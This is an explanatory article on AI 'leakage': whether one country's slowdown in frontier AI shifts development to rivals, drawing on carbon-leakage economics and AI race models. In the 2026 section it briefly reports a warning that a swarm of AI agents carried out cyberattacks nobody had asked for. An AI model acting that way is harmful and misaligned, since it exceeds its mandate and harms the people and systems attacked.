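# Leakage of AI development to less-regulated countries: would a national slowdown raise risk elsewhere?

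## What does it mean for AI development to leak abroad?

In AI regulation, leakage is an increase in AI development abroad caused by one country slowing its own. Suppose a country makes its AI developers wait ninety days after finishing a model before they train a stronger one. During those ninety days, a developer in another country with no such rule hires some of the engineers left idle, rents data-centre space that their employers no longer need, and signs up customers who would otherwise have bought the delayed model. Part of the halted work has then moved abroad. If the foreign developer is also more careless, the rule may leave the world in more danger than before.

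Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A slowdown is any rule or agreement that slows this work. The home country is the country that adopts a slowdown, and a rival is a country that could build frontier AI but does not adopt one. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI, measured by the calculations they can perform.

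In climate policy, economists call the same effect carbon leakage. When one country taxes the emissions of its steelworks, steelworks elsewhere produce and emit more. The economists' measure, the leakage rate (L), also applies to AI development. It is the increase abroad divided by the decrease at home. If development falls by 100 units at home and rises by 14 abroad, L is 14% and the world total falls by 86. At 100%, the slowdown only moves development abroad, and above 100% it increases the world total.

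L can also be negative. Developers abroad learn a good deal from the leading developers without paying for it, through published research and departing staff (economists call this spillover). They also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy part of its ability cheaply. When the leading developers slow down, there is less to copy. If development abroad slows too, the result is negative leakage.

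L does not count the lead a country loses by slowing down, which people often have in mind when they talk about leakage. Suppose the home country's best AI is six months ahead of its rival's, and the home country stops development for three months while the rival carries on exactly as before. The lead halves, but L is zero because the slowdown caused no extra work abroad.

The analogy with carbon is also imperfect. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, but AI development has no comparable standard unit. An analyst could measure it in compute, researchers, or months of progress, and get a different L each time. A unit of development may also be riskier in one country than in another. The relative hazard, k, accounts for this difference. It is the risk from a unit of development abroad divided by the risk from the same unit at home. If k is 2,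 the 14 extra units abroad carry as much risk as 28 at home, and net global risk (the change in risk from all countries' AI development together) falls by the equivalent of 72 home units instead of 86.

### Costs, benefits and side effects

Cost-benefit analysis is the usual way to decide whether a regulation is worth having. An analyst compares the future with the rule to the future without it, lists the differences that matter to people, puts a value on each (in money where possible, weighted by probability where the outcome is uncertain) and subtracts the costs from the benefits. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996) describes a "hard" version, in which the result settles the matter, and a "soft" version, in which the result informs a decision that also depends on things nobody can price. Only the soft version looks realistic for AI, since nobody has good probabilities for the worst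 harms. Even a soft analysis can go badly wrong if the analyst leaves out effects in other countries.

Esty was reviewing *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), in which John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out terms for this kind of mistake. The target risk is the one a regulator is trying to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one that the measure creates or increases in the process. One of the book's examples is the American fuel-economy standard for cars. Efficient cars are cheaper to run, so people drive them more, which offsets some of the fuel saving. The standard also led manufacturers to build smaller cars, whose occupants are more likely to die in a crash.

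*Risk-risk tradeoffs* (2017) draws a case closer to leakage from the same book. The United States halted logging on large tracts of the Pacific Northwest to protect the spotted owl, and buyers turned to less sustainable cellulose from Siberia and from Brazilian eucalyptus plantations.

Graham and Wiener classify countervailing risks by whether the danger and the people exposed to it stay the same, and AI leakage could fall into several of their categories. If an AI accident in the rival country would harm everyone on earth, leakage is a risk offset, because it exposes the same people to the same danger and cancels part of the gain. If the harm would stay inside the rival's borders, leakage is a risk transfer. If the rival gains military strength from its progress, leakage is a risk substitution, because the home population faces a different danger. An analysis that adds these together as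 "risk abroad" will hide a disagreement about whose safety counts.

Graham and Wiener argue that regulators tend to neglect countervailing risks outside their jurisdiction because the people who bear them have no voice in the decision. AI doesn't fit this pattern well, since the danger from abroad is among the first objections that opponents of a slowdown raise. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998) contains a caution that may be more useful. It lists airbags that kill children, flood levees that worsen floods, and several other cases. Wiener says the list shows how common such tradeoffs are, but warns that some of the claims are no doubt exaggerated. He wants regulators to seek the largest net reduction in risk, which requires measuring both the risk they remove and the risk they add.

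### Kinds of slowdown

The amount of work that could leak depends on how much a rule stops. Disclosure and testing rules are the mildest. They require a developer to report incidents, assess a model's dangers or let outsiders examine it. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, points out that the United States could help companies report incidents, or clarify who is liable for harm, without delaying its own developers. Limits on publishing research and on sharing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would slow foreign developers more than American ones. Testing delays a developer mainly when the developer must finish the tests before going ahead.

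A fixed wait between models goes further. The developer may finish a model but must then wait a set period before using it to improve the next one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days when Lifland (2026) estimated its effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland made the generous assumption that the wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, though these are medians from wide distributions.

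Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model (pretraining is the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Using the same modelling, Lifland estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's research continued in the meantime. If that is even roughly right, calendar weeks are a poor measure of the decrease at home. That decrease is the denominator of L, so an analyst who uses six weeks instead of three days will get a leakage rate that is far too low.

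A cap on research compute limits how much computing a company may use to develop better AI, but not how much it uses to serve customers. It applies continuously, whereas a required wait applies only after each new model. A full pause stops the development of more capable systems until a set date or until some condition is met. Lifland would like the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. A stronger rule stops more work at home and gives companies more to gain by escaping it, so the leakage rate for a testing requirement is a poor guide to the rate for a pause.

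### Three claims that travel together

The warning that a slowdown will backfire usually contains three claims, and each of them could be true while the other two are false.

One form of leakage is firms moving abroad. To escape a rule this way, a company needs chips, electricity, staff who are willing to go, and a host government that will not bring in the same rule a year later. Stein-Perlman thought that whether firms would move was one of the two most important questions in the dispute, but did not know the answer and asked readers who did to get in touch.

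A slowdown can also let rivals already abroad gain ground, even if no developers relocate. A rival may speed up because talent and investment become easier to get or because its government sees an opening, which is leakage in the strict sense. Or it may keep going at the same pace while the leader stands still. How much either matters depends on how far behind the rival was, how much compute it can get, and how much of its progress came from spillovers from the leader.

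The remaining claim, that AI built abroad is less safe, concerns k rather than quantity. Stein-Perlman's impression in 2023 was that the leading American labs were a lot safer than the leading Chinese ones. But "abroad" also includes Canada and Britain, and there is no obvious reason to expect a company to become more reckless by moving to either.

Showing that a slowdown raises net global risk requires a combination of these claims. As long as L is below 100%, extra work abroad can outweigh the reduction at home only if that work is also more dangerous, and it must be far more dangerous if L is small. A slowdown could also raise risk by letting a rival take the lead, if that makes the work the rival was already doing more dangerous. This might happen if the first country to build some system can dictate terms to the rest. Someone who holds that view can oppose a slowdown even if they think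 leakage is zero. Stein-Perlman guessed, on balance, that the United States should avoid slowing its leading labs much, but said he would change his mind if foreign labs turned out to be further behind, or American ones less safe by comparison, than he believed.

### Where the argument came from

By the end of 2022, a familiar objection to slowing AI was that pressure for caution would mostly slow the United States, and that people elsewhere would then go fast and decide how things turn out. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) took this objection from a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, did not claim to know that slowing down was right, but she thought that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea without examining it, largely because they pictured an arms race.

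Grace made the point with simple games. In her arms race, a side spends one unit to build weapons, and a side that out-builds the other takes ten units from it. Each side then does better to build, whatever the other does. This changes if any building carries a 50% chance of destroying everything both sides own. A side that builds alone can then expect to lose one unit, and a side that holds back while the other builds can expect to lose ten. If both build, each can expect to lose six, and if neither builds, neither loses anything. Each side now does best to copy the other, so a slowdown at home gives the rival a reason to slow as well, and leakage is negative. Grace says she invented the numbers. The argument also depends on what the rival believes, because a rival that thinks the danger is slight will still see building as its better move.

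Leakage first appeared in the literature on frontier AI regulation as "regulatory flight". *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for the most capable models. It briefly acknowledged that such rules could be counterproductive if AI companies moved to places with lighter ones, and suggested applying them to any model that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever its developer is based. Companies that moved would then still have a reason to comply, because they want those customers, who are unlikely to move abroad to use a different chatbot. Trade policy uses a similar measure called a border adjustment, a charge or rule that holds imports to the standard domestic producers must meet.

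The remedy works fairly well against firms that move abroad, but much less well against a rival that can do without customers in the home country, or a developer that keeps its best model in-house and uses it for research. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have a significant impact before its developer releases it widely.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), published in September 2023 during an online debate about pausing AI, was the fullest early statement of the case against a pause. Nora Belrose argued that any realistic pause would leave out major countries. She predicted that illegal labs in the pausing countries would train their models remotely on hardware abroad, and that the least safety-conscious researchers would join foreign companies, many without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would court AI investment in the hope of leaping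 ahead. Belrose expected each of these changes to shift work to people who took less care.

These were forecasts, and she offered little evidence for them. Her assumption that AI in the non-pausing countries would keep improving "at a steady but somewhat reduced pace" also fits poorly with her others. If she meant slower than without the pause, then total leakage in her scenario is negative, and her case depends mostly on who does the work and how carefully. Her case also doesn't depend on leakage alone, since she opposed even a worldwide pause because she feared the global government that would have to enforce it.

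Grace had replied to the general worry a few months earlier, in an essay for Time. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because he trusts himself to do it more carefully than Bob, who might also try. The analogy fits the case where one careless runner drowns everyone, but it leaves open what the others should do if Bob is already running.

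The question became pressing in the second half of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. In September, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was now speeding up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. By November he was proposing American legislation to slow the work, but he still rejected a pause because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

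## How could a slowdown in one country change AI development in others?

Carbon leakage happens through fuel markets, goods markets and government decisions, and most of these routes have a counterpart in AI. When AI development falls at home, some routes increase it abroad and others reduce it, and L is their net effect.

### What could raise development abroad

The most familiar route is relocation, in which a company barred from running a project at home runs it abroad. Climate economists call this the pollution haven hypothesis. The more readily buyers swap one country's steel for another's, the more production a carbon tax drives abroad. *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers* (Gerlagh and Kuik, 2007) describes an extreme case in which buyers treat such goods as identical wherever they come from. Almost all the production then moves, and leakage can exceed 100% if the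 foreign plants use more energy for the same output. AI is close to this extreme for customers, who can use a chatbot over the internet without caring where its developer trained it, but moving the development itself is harder.

Even if no company moves, a slowdown frees chips and staff that someone else can use. The carbon counterpart is the world energy market. When one group of countries burns less coal and oil, the price falls and everyone else burns more. Gerlagh and Kuik derive a formula for this, which in slightly condensed notation is

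L = (1 − θ)X / [(1 − θ)X + ψ]

Here θ is the share of the world's energy that the taxing country uses. X is the percentage by which users cut consumption when the price rises by 1%, and ψ is the percentage by which producers cut output when the price falls by 1%. Suppose θ and X are both 0.5. If ψ is 2, L is 0.25 divided by 2.25, or 11%. If ψ is zero, so that producers sell the same amount at any price, L is 100%, and users abroad burn every barrel the home country saves.

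The supply of advanced chips is nearly fixed over a few months, because chip factories take years to build, and the supply of experienced researchers isn't much more flexible. So the formula implies that in the short run, much of what the home country stops using would leak abroad. Over several years, chipmakers would build fewer factories and less would leak. This assumes that the freed chips reach the rival, but home developers might use them to serve customers, or export controls might keep them in the country.

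In carbon modelling, at least, leakage seems to happen less through companies relocating than through the energy market, though people who worry about an AI slowdown tend to talk about companies leaving. Gerlagh and Kuik compared 17 leakage estimates from large economic models and found lower leakage where the supply of energy responded more to its price. We would expect this if leakage happened mainly through the energy market, and the opposite if it happened mainly through relocation.

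Foreign developers could also gain customers and investors. *Carbon Leakage Revisited* (Di Maria and van der Werf, 2006) calls the carbon version of this the terms-of-trade effect. A cap on emissions makes energy-intensive goods scarce at home, so their price rises and foreign producers expand. In AI, revenue from customers who switch would help pay for the foreign developer's next training run, but customers will switch only if its current model is a good enough substitute.

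Finally, a rival government may decide to speed up. In climate policy, the reason is free-riding. If each extra tonne of carbon does more damage than the one before, a cut by one country makes emissions elsewhere less harmful, so other governments have less reason to hold back. A government would more likely speed up its AI programme because the leader's pause makes the race look winnable. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the university institute Perry World House and the think tank RAND, already predicted that the race between the United States and China would intensify because of their wider rivalry. Some acceleration after a pause might therefore have happened anyway, and that part would not count as leakage.

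### What could lower it

A slowdown in the leading country leaves rivals with less to copy. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists free-riding on the front-runner's research among the advantages of entering a market late. The effect may be delayed, because a rival nine months behind may still have nine months of the leader's past work to absorb. A three-month pause might therefore not slow that rival, but a two-year pause could slow it considerably. How much Chinese developers draw on American models is a separate, empirical question.

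Other governments may adopt similar rules. People usually hope they will follow a good example, but they may also act out of self-interest if the slowdown reveals something the first country knows. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, considers a country that has privately learned that cutting emissions is cheap. It can't prove this just by saying so, but it can by making a cut so large that no government would choose it if cuts were expensive. Since costs are similar across countries, others then cut more as well. Brandt (2013) finds the same response when the country privately knows that the damage from emissions is high. This second case is closer to AI, because the country with the most capable systems sees their dangers first, and giving up part of a valuable lead would be fairly convincing evidence that it takes them seriously. The argument fails if the rival thinks the slowdown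 is fake or was made for domestic political reasons. Brandt (2003) also identifies a kind of winner's curse, in which the country that moves first is likely to be the one that most overestimates how others will respond.

Safety methods may also spread abroad, much as cleaner technology does. If developers at home use the extra time to find better ways of testing and controlling AI systems, developers abroad can adopt them. This would mainly lower k, the danger of each unit of foreign work, and might have little effect on the amount of that work.

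A safety advance could backfire by encouraging rivals to deploy powerful technology sooner. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) describes a race in which each side can deploy the most powerful technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. In one example with fairly low hostility, both sides hold back at first if the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing disaster, but deploy it immediately if the chance is below about 17%. A safety advance that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, though a much larger advance would make it less likely.

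The last effect is reduced competitive pressure. A developer may skip tests because a competitor is close, and if that competitor slows down, the developer can take the time to run them. Climate policy has no close counterpart to this effect, since steelmakers aren't competing to burn coal first.

### How carbon leakage could be negative

Gerlagh and Kuik worked out how large a spillover would have to be to turn leakage negative. When a carbon tax raises energy prices, firms save energy partly by changing how they use existing equipment and partly by inventing better equipment. If foreign firms can use the inventions for free, they need less energy too. Whether leakage turns negative therefore depends mainly on the share of the saving that comes from new technology.

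One study used a large model of the world economy to estimate how technology spillovers would affect leakage under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. Without spillovers, leakage was 13.8% if the United States and Australia took part and 16.8% if they did not. Leakage fell to zero and then became negative once new, freely shared technology accounted for 20% to 30% of the energy saving.

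These results come from simulations that assume technology flows freely, and they also depend on the same supply response as before. With one set of plausible values in the simpler model, including a ψ of 2, leakage turns negative when technology accounts for more than 28% of the saving. If ψ is only 0.1, the required share is 556%, which is impossible. When the supply of energy barely changes, the energy one country saves is burned somewhere, however much technology improves.

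Di Maria and van der Werf reach negative leakage by a different mechanism. They model two identical countries, one of which caps its emissions. Inventors sell to both countries and can choose whether to improve machines that use energy or machines that use labour. Leakage is always positive if inventors can't choose. When they can, the cap has two opposing effects on their choice. It makes energy scarce, which raises the price of energy-intensive goods and the reward for improving the machines that make them, but it also shrinks the market for those machines. When buyers can easily switch to other goods, the smaller market matters more, and inventors turn to labour-using machines. The country without a cap then gets better labour-using machines too, and shifts some of its workers out of energy production. Leakage is negative if the elasticity of demand for energy is above 2, meaning that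 a 1% rise in its relative price cuts relative demand by more than 2%. They leave open whether real demand is that elastic.

The AI equivalent would be a chip designer or toolmaker that sells to developers everywhere. If its largest customers slow down, it has less reason to build products for frontier training, so the rival's developers also end up with worse tools. The effect is weaker if the rival has its own suppliers.

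The spillover argument for carbon does not carry over to every kind of AI slowdown. A carbon tax leads to more knowledge that reduces emissions, and a broad AI slowdown leads to less knowledge that speeds up development, so both can make leakage negative. But a rule that caps only compute gives home developers a strong reason to invent methods that need less of it. If those methods spread, rivals can do more with the chips they already have. A compute cap that does not restrict publication could therefore raise L through the same spread of technology that lowers it for carbon.

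### When one country holds back alone

*Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) is the standard analysis of a country that cuts its emissions alone. In its model, countries all choose at the same time how much to cut. Each benefits from the world's total cut but pays only for its own. One country then starts to value cuts for their own sake, as well as for the cleaner environment, and cuts more.

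Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, give a numerical example with a home country and four others. For each of the other four, cutting one more unit of emissions is worth 500 minus the total cuts of all five countries, and costs six times what that country is already cutting. At the start, each of the four cuts 47 units and the home country, which values cuts less, cuts 30, for a total of 218. One more unit is then worth 282 to each of the four and costs 6 × 47 = 282, so they have no reason to change.

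Now the home country raises its cut to 40. If the other four countries left their cuts unchanged, the total would be 228, and one more unit would be worth 272 to each of them but cost 282. So they reduce their cuts to 46 each, which brings the total to 224 and makes the value of another unit (276) equal to its cost (6 × 46). The home country has cut ten more units and the others four fewer, so L is 40%.

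In this kind of model, the extra effort always does some good if no negotiations follow. Hoel also showed that it can do harm if they do, because a country that has already cut its emissions bargains from a weaker position, and total emissions can end up higher than if it had waited. This is a problem for Lifland's proposal to pause first and negotiate with China during the pause, because a country that has already paused has less to offer, although it can still threaten to start again.

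Hoel did not consider whether other countries might imitate the one that acts. Sturm and Weimann tested this with 120 economics students, who played ten rounds of the five-country game for money in groups of five. In half the groups, one player moved first and the others saw the choice before making their own. The leaders mostly began close to the level that was best for the whole group. A few followers responded in kind, but most took advantage of the leaders. The students had attended an hour-long lesson beforehand on both the best outcome for the group and the gains from deviating. This may have encouraged them to free-ride, though government ministers also know about free-riding.

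In *Free trade and global warming*, Copeland and Taylor (2005) add trade to the analysis. They split a country's response to emissions cuts elsewhere into free-riding, substitution (carbon leakage proper) and an income effect. Changes in income affect how much people are willing to pay for lower emissions. When all three effects are included, cuts in rich countries can lead to cuts in poorer ones.

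Hoel's result depends on diminishing returns, where the more one country does, the less another country's effort is worth. AI risk may work differently. Suppose two countries each run a project with an independent 50% chance of destroying everyone. The rival can raise the world's chance of survival from 25% to 50% by stopping its project while the home country continues. If the home country has already stopped, the rival can raise that chance from 50% to 100%, which is twice the gain. A selfish rival that believed these numbers would therefore have more reason to stop after the home country did, as in Grace's arms-race game.

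### Races with a safety trade-off

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race between teams. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team's system works. An enmity of 1 means a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

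If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better to rush past it. If the leader loses half its lead but stays ahead, its own safety level falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%.

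Armstrong and colleagues studied only teams that choose their own safety level, but the same arithmetic applies when a law sets the leader's level and leaves the laggard free to choose. Suppose the law requires a safety level of 0.5. The laggard has to make up a gap of 0.2, so it can win with any level below 0.3. If it wins at just under 0.3, its expected payoff is about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. So it overtakes, but has no reason to take more risk than winning requires. The table gives the outcome for laws of different strictness.

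| Safety level required of the leader | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (leader chooses 0.25) | Leader | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.3 | Laggard | just under 0.1 | about 90% |
| 0.5 | Laggard | just under 0.3 | about 70% |
| 1 | Laggard | just under 0.8 | about 20% |

The mild law is the worst of the four options. It slows the leader enough that the laggard wins, but the laggard still has to skip most safety precautions to do so. The laggard also wins under the strict laws, but they reduce the danger because it no longer has to hurry. The laggard takes more care under any of these laws than with no law, when it would run at a safety level of 0.05 to remain a threat to the leader, so the mild law raises the risk only because it changes who wins.

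This table isn't a direct guide to policy, because it assumes that the laggard knows exactly how far behind it is, that the better score always wins, and that the laggard uses all its spare time for safety. If the laggard used that time to build something stronger, or didn't believe in the danger, the result in favor of strict laws would no longer hold. Still, the table is a reason to doubt that a weaker rule is always the safer choice for a country that acts alone.

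The paper also covers races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with three teams and 50% with two. A country that drops out of a crowded race altogether might therefore reduce the pressure on the remaining teams.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the competitor with the better score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assume that a better score raises the chance of winning. Their players are two states, whose choices and payoffs are otherwise much like those in the earlier model. They add decisiveness, which measures how much a small advantage improves the odds. Suppose the two states are level and one of them gives up 0.1 of performance to be safer. If decisiveness is 1, the other's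 chance of winning rises from 50% to 52%. If it is 10, the chance rises to 73%. A country that is careful alone therefore gives up little of its chance of winning when luck plays a large part in research, but much more when the next step is predictable and the stronger programme will almost certainly take it first. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk usually rises with decisiveness, because both sides then have more to gain from cutting corners.

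In this model, when states can see each other's progress, both relax if they discover that they are far apart and cut corners if they discover that they are close. On balance, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only if the race is highly decisive. A rival's mistaken beliefs can matter as much as the real gap. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, apparently hoping that the United States would give up the race. American officials thought they were far behind and sped up instead. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A government that slows its AI programme should therefore consider how large its rival thinks the remaining gap is. The worst case in the model is a highly decisive race in which the slowdown turns a wide gap into a narrow one that both sides can see.

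In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness contribute to one, which seems closer to AI, where several developers might build dangerous systems at about the same time. Both sides then take less care, because each controls only part of the risk and would rather the other side reduce it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* adds time by modeling two states that learn about a technology gradually and decide in each period whether to deploy some version of it or wait. The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets minus its enmity toward the winner (between 0 and 1), and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. A state that knows more can achieve the same performance more safely. A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or doesn't much mind losing. A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile and just capable enough to win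 by gambling on technology it doesn't yet understand.

A slowdown by the leader could raise or lower the risk. A rival that was too far behind to compete may start taking large risks once it has a chance. A rival that was already taking large risks may become more cautious as it catches up, since it can now compete without them. This second result depends on the assumption that a rival becomes safer as it gains knowledge. A rival that copies an AI system's abilities without learning how its developer tested and controlled it might not become any more careful.

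A leading country could also share other discoveries with a lagging one that agrees to give up a particular dangerous technology, a pact that Stafford and Trager (2022) consider in *The IAEA Solution*. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the benefit of coming first is large, it works only if the gap between the two countries is moderate. A leader that slows down alone changes that gap, and therefore the chance of a deal.

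All these race models are limited for measuring leakage because they treat capability, or the speed at which states learn, as given, and let the players choose how much risk to take. They are therefore more useful for estimating k and predicting who wins than for estimating L. Most of them also assume that the race has a finish line. Askell and colleagues point out that AI may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that speed is worth less if coming first brings little lasting advantage. In that case, a leader that slowed down temporarily would lose some sales and influence, but not the whole race.

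### What decides the sign of L

Theory alone doesn't determine whether L is positive or negative. Suppose a slowdown removes 100 units of work at home, freed chips, staff and customers add 20 units abroad, and rivals do 30 units less because they have less to copy. If foreign governments don't react, L is −10%. If one of them responds with a programme worth 25 units, L is 15%. These numbers are invented, and an analyst would need real estimates of all three effects.

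The first effect depends on how many of the freed chips and people can reach a rival, and on how quickly suppliers cut back when demand falls. The second depends on what share of a rival's progress comes from the leader and how long the leader's advances take to reach it. The government response is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how likely officials think a disaster is, how badly they want to win, and how far behind they believe they are. All three also depend on how long the slowdown lasts. Customers can switch in weeks, but a rival may take many months to run out of things to copy, so L could be positive early in a pause and negative later.

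## What has carbon pricing shown about leakage?

Nobody has yet measured leakage from an AI slowdown, but economists have studied leakage from carbon pricing for decades. Before a scheme starts, they forecast L with models of the world economy. Afterwards, they look for leakage in company and customs records. The forecasts average between 14% and 27%, depending on which studies are counted. Most measurements in Europe found less, but they mostly cover years when permits were cheap and many factories got them free. Newer studies of later years do find leakage.

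### What the models forecast

To forecast a leakage rate, modellers divide the world economy into regions and industries and specify how buyers and sellers in each respond to prices. They fit the model to real trade data and run it twice, once with a carbon price in some countries and once without. Suppose the price cuts emissions in those countries from 1,000 units to 800 and raises emissions in the rest of the world from 5,000 to 5,028. The leakage rate, L, is then 28 divided by 200, or 14%.

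*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) found the same average across 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Estimates typically lay between 5% and 25% when the countries with a carbon price did not also charge for the carbon in imports. The highest was 41%, and none was negative.

The results depend a good deal on assumptions. If modellers assume that buyers switch readily between domestic and foreign versions of a product, the leakage rate is about 3.4 percentage points higher than if they assume the opposite. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 6 points higher than models of single industries, probably because most of the single-industry models leave out the world energy market. Branger and Quirion found that such differences explained only about half of the variation. They also note that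 modellers see one another's results and can adjust their own settings, so agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks.

L falls as more countries join. In the same analysis, expanding the group from Europe alone (15% of world emissions in 2004) to most rich countries plus China (71%) lowers L by about 7 points. A larger group leaves fewer places for production to move to, and fewer users abroad to burn the fuel that the group saves.

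Leakage can be high when a small country acts alone. A Danish estimate for Denmark is about 70%, and the energy market may not account for all of it. With X at 0.5 and ψ at 2, Gerlagh and Kuik's formula gives leakage of only 20% for a country that uses a negligible share of the world's energy. Unless the supply of energy responds much less to price than this assumes, most of the rest must come from trade, since Denmark's customers can easily buy from its neighbours.

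Leakage also depends on which countries join. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) cites a model in which leakage through trade drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's effort, because China has a huge market and makes many energy-intensive goods.

Their own review covers forecasts of leakage from emissions trading schemes, in which firms buy and sell a limited number of permits to emit. The forecasts range from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Covering another tenth of the world's emissions lowers the forecast by almost 5 percentage points, more than three times the effect that Branger and Quirion found. The two reviews also differ on whether whole-economy models give higher or lower rates than narrower ones. We can be fairly confident that larger groups leak less, but not about how much less.

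Models also differ on whether a stricter policy has a higher leakage rate. Branger and Quirion describe one in which the leakage rate for Europe falls from 32% to 27% as the required cut rises from 10% to 30%, and another in which it rises from 15% to 21%. A stricter target pushes more emissions abroad but also cuts more at home, so the ratio of the two can rise or fall.

### What happened in Europe

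The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, is the carbon price that economists have studied most. Power stations and large factories must hand in one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and regulators limit the number of permits.

*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of the EU Emissions Trading System on French manufacturers. Under the scheme, a plant that burns fuel is covered only if its capacity is at least 20 megawatts. A firm with a 25-megawatt plant and a 5-megawatt plant is therefore regulated, while a firm with two 15-megawatt plants is not, although both have 30 megawatts in total. Because of rules like this, the researchers could compare 149 regulated firms with similar unregulated firms in the same industries.

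The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% in 2005–2007 and by 16% in 2008–2012, relative to unregulated firms. Their output and employment did not detectably fall, and they seem to have invested in cleaner equipment. If they had instead started buying the dirtiest parts of their products from abroad, their imports should have risen. The estimated rise was 4.5%, well within the margin of error. Even at the top of that margin, imports would explain only about a tenth of the fall in emissions per euro of value added in 2008–2012. However, in a much smaller sample of very closely matched firms, the cut in emissions is no longer statistically significant.

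Multinational companies should find it easiest to shift work abroad, because they already have sites there. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) used 2007 to 2014 emissions reports from 1,122 multinationals, including 261 with plants in the European scheme. If these regulated companies had been moving emissions out of Europe, Europe's share of their total should have fallen compared with other multinationals, but it did not. The data rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that more than about 14% of the companies' European cuts came from moving emissions to their sites elsewhere. The regulated companies also emitted less outside Europe when carbon prices were higher, which suggests negative leakage, but this finding is less certain.

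Carbon pricing may affect where companies build new plants even if it doesn't make them close existing ones. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2022), in *Environmental Policy and Investment Location*, studied where firms in the scheme built new plants between 2005 and 2012. They estimated what each firm would pay for carbon in each country, given its technology and local fuel prices. Firms were less likely to build where carbon cost them more, and the most polluting firms responded most, but the total investment diverted was small. The effect disappeared when they ignored differences between firms, so studies that use industry averages could easily miss it. The investment that does move may do a lot of damage, because the same plant could emit up to 15 times as much in a country with no carbon price and cheap coal and oil.

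The studies so far all follow firms that the scheme regulates. *Firms’ Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) also covers their customers. It uses French customs records to compare imports of goods whose production in Europe the scheme covers, such as steel and cement, with imports of other goods. By 2019, the average French manufacturer bought 34% of its imports of the regulated goods from outside the European Union, up from 29.7% before the scheme. These are shares of imports, so the 4.3-point increase is not a leakage rate. An earlier summary of the work, *Carbon leakage through firms’ supply chain adaptation*, attributes the shift entirely to firms outside the scheme. A carmaker, for example, needs no permits for the steel it buys, but if its European supplier passes on the carbon price, it can buy from Turkey instead.

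This need not contradict Colmer and colleagues, whose data end in 2012 and leave out most of these customers. The shift in imports became statistically significant only in 2013. Liberty Street Economics' *What Can Undermine a Carbon Tax?* (2026) links the growth in these imports to rising carbon prices, but permits cost only about €4 in 2013, which doesn't fit that explanation very well. Firms may have been acting on the prices they expected later, or foreign suppliers may have become more attractive for other reasons.

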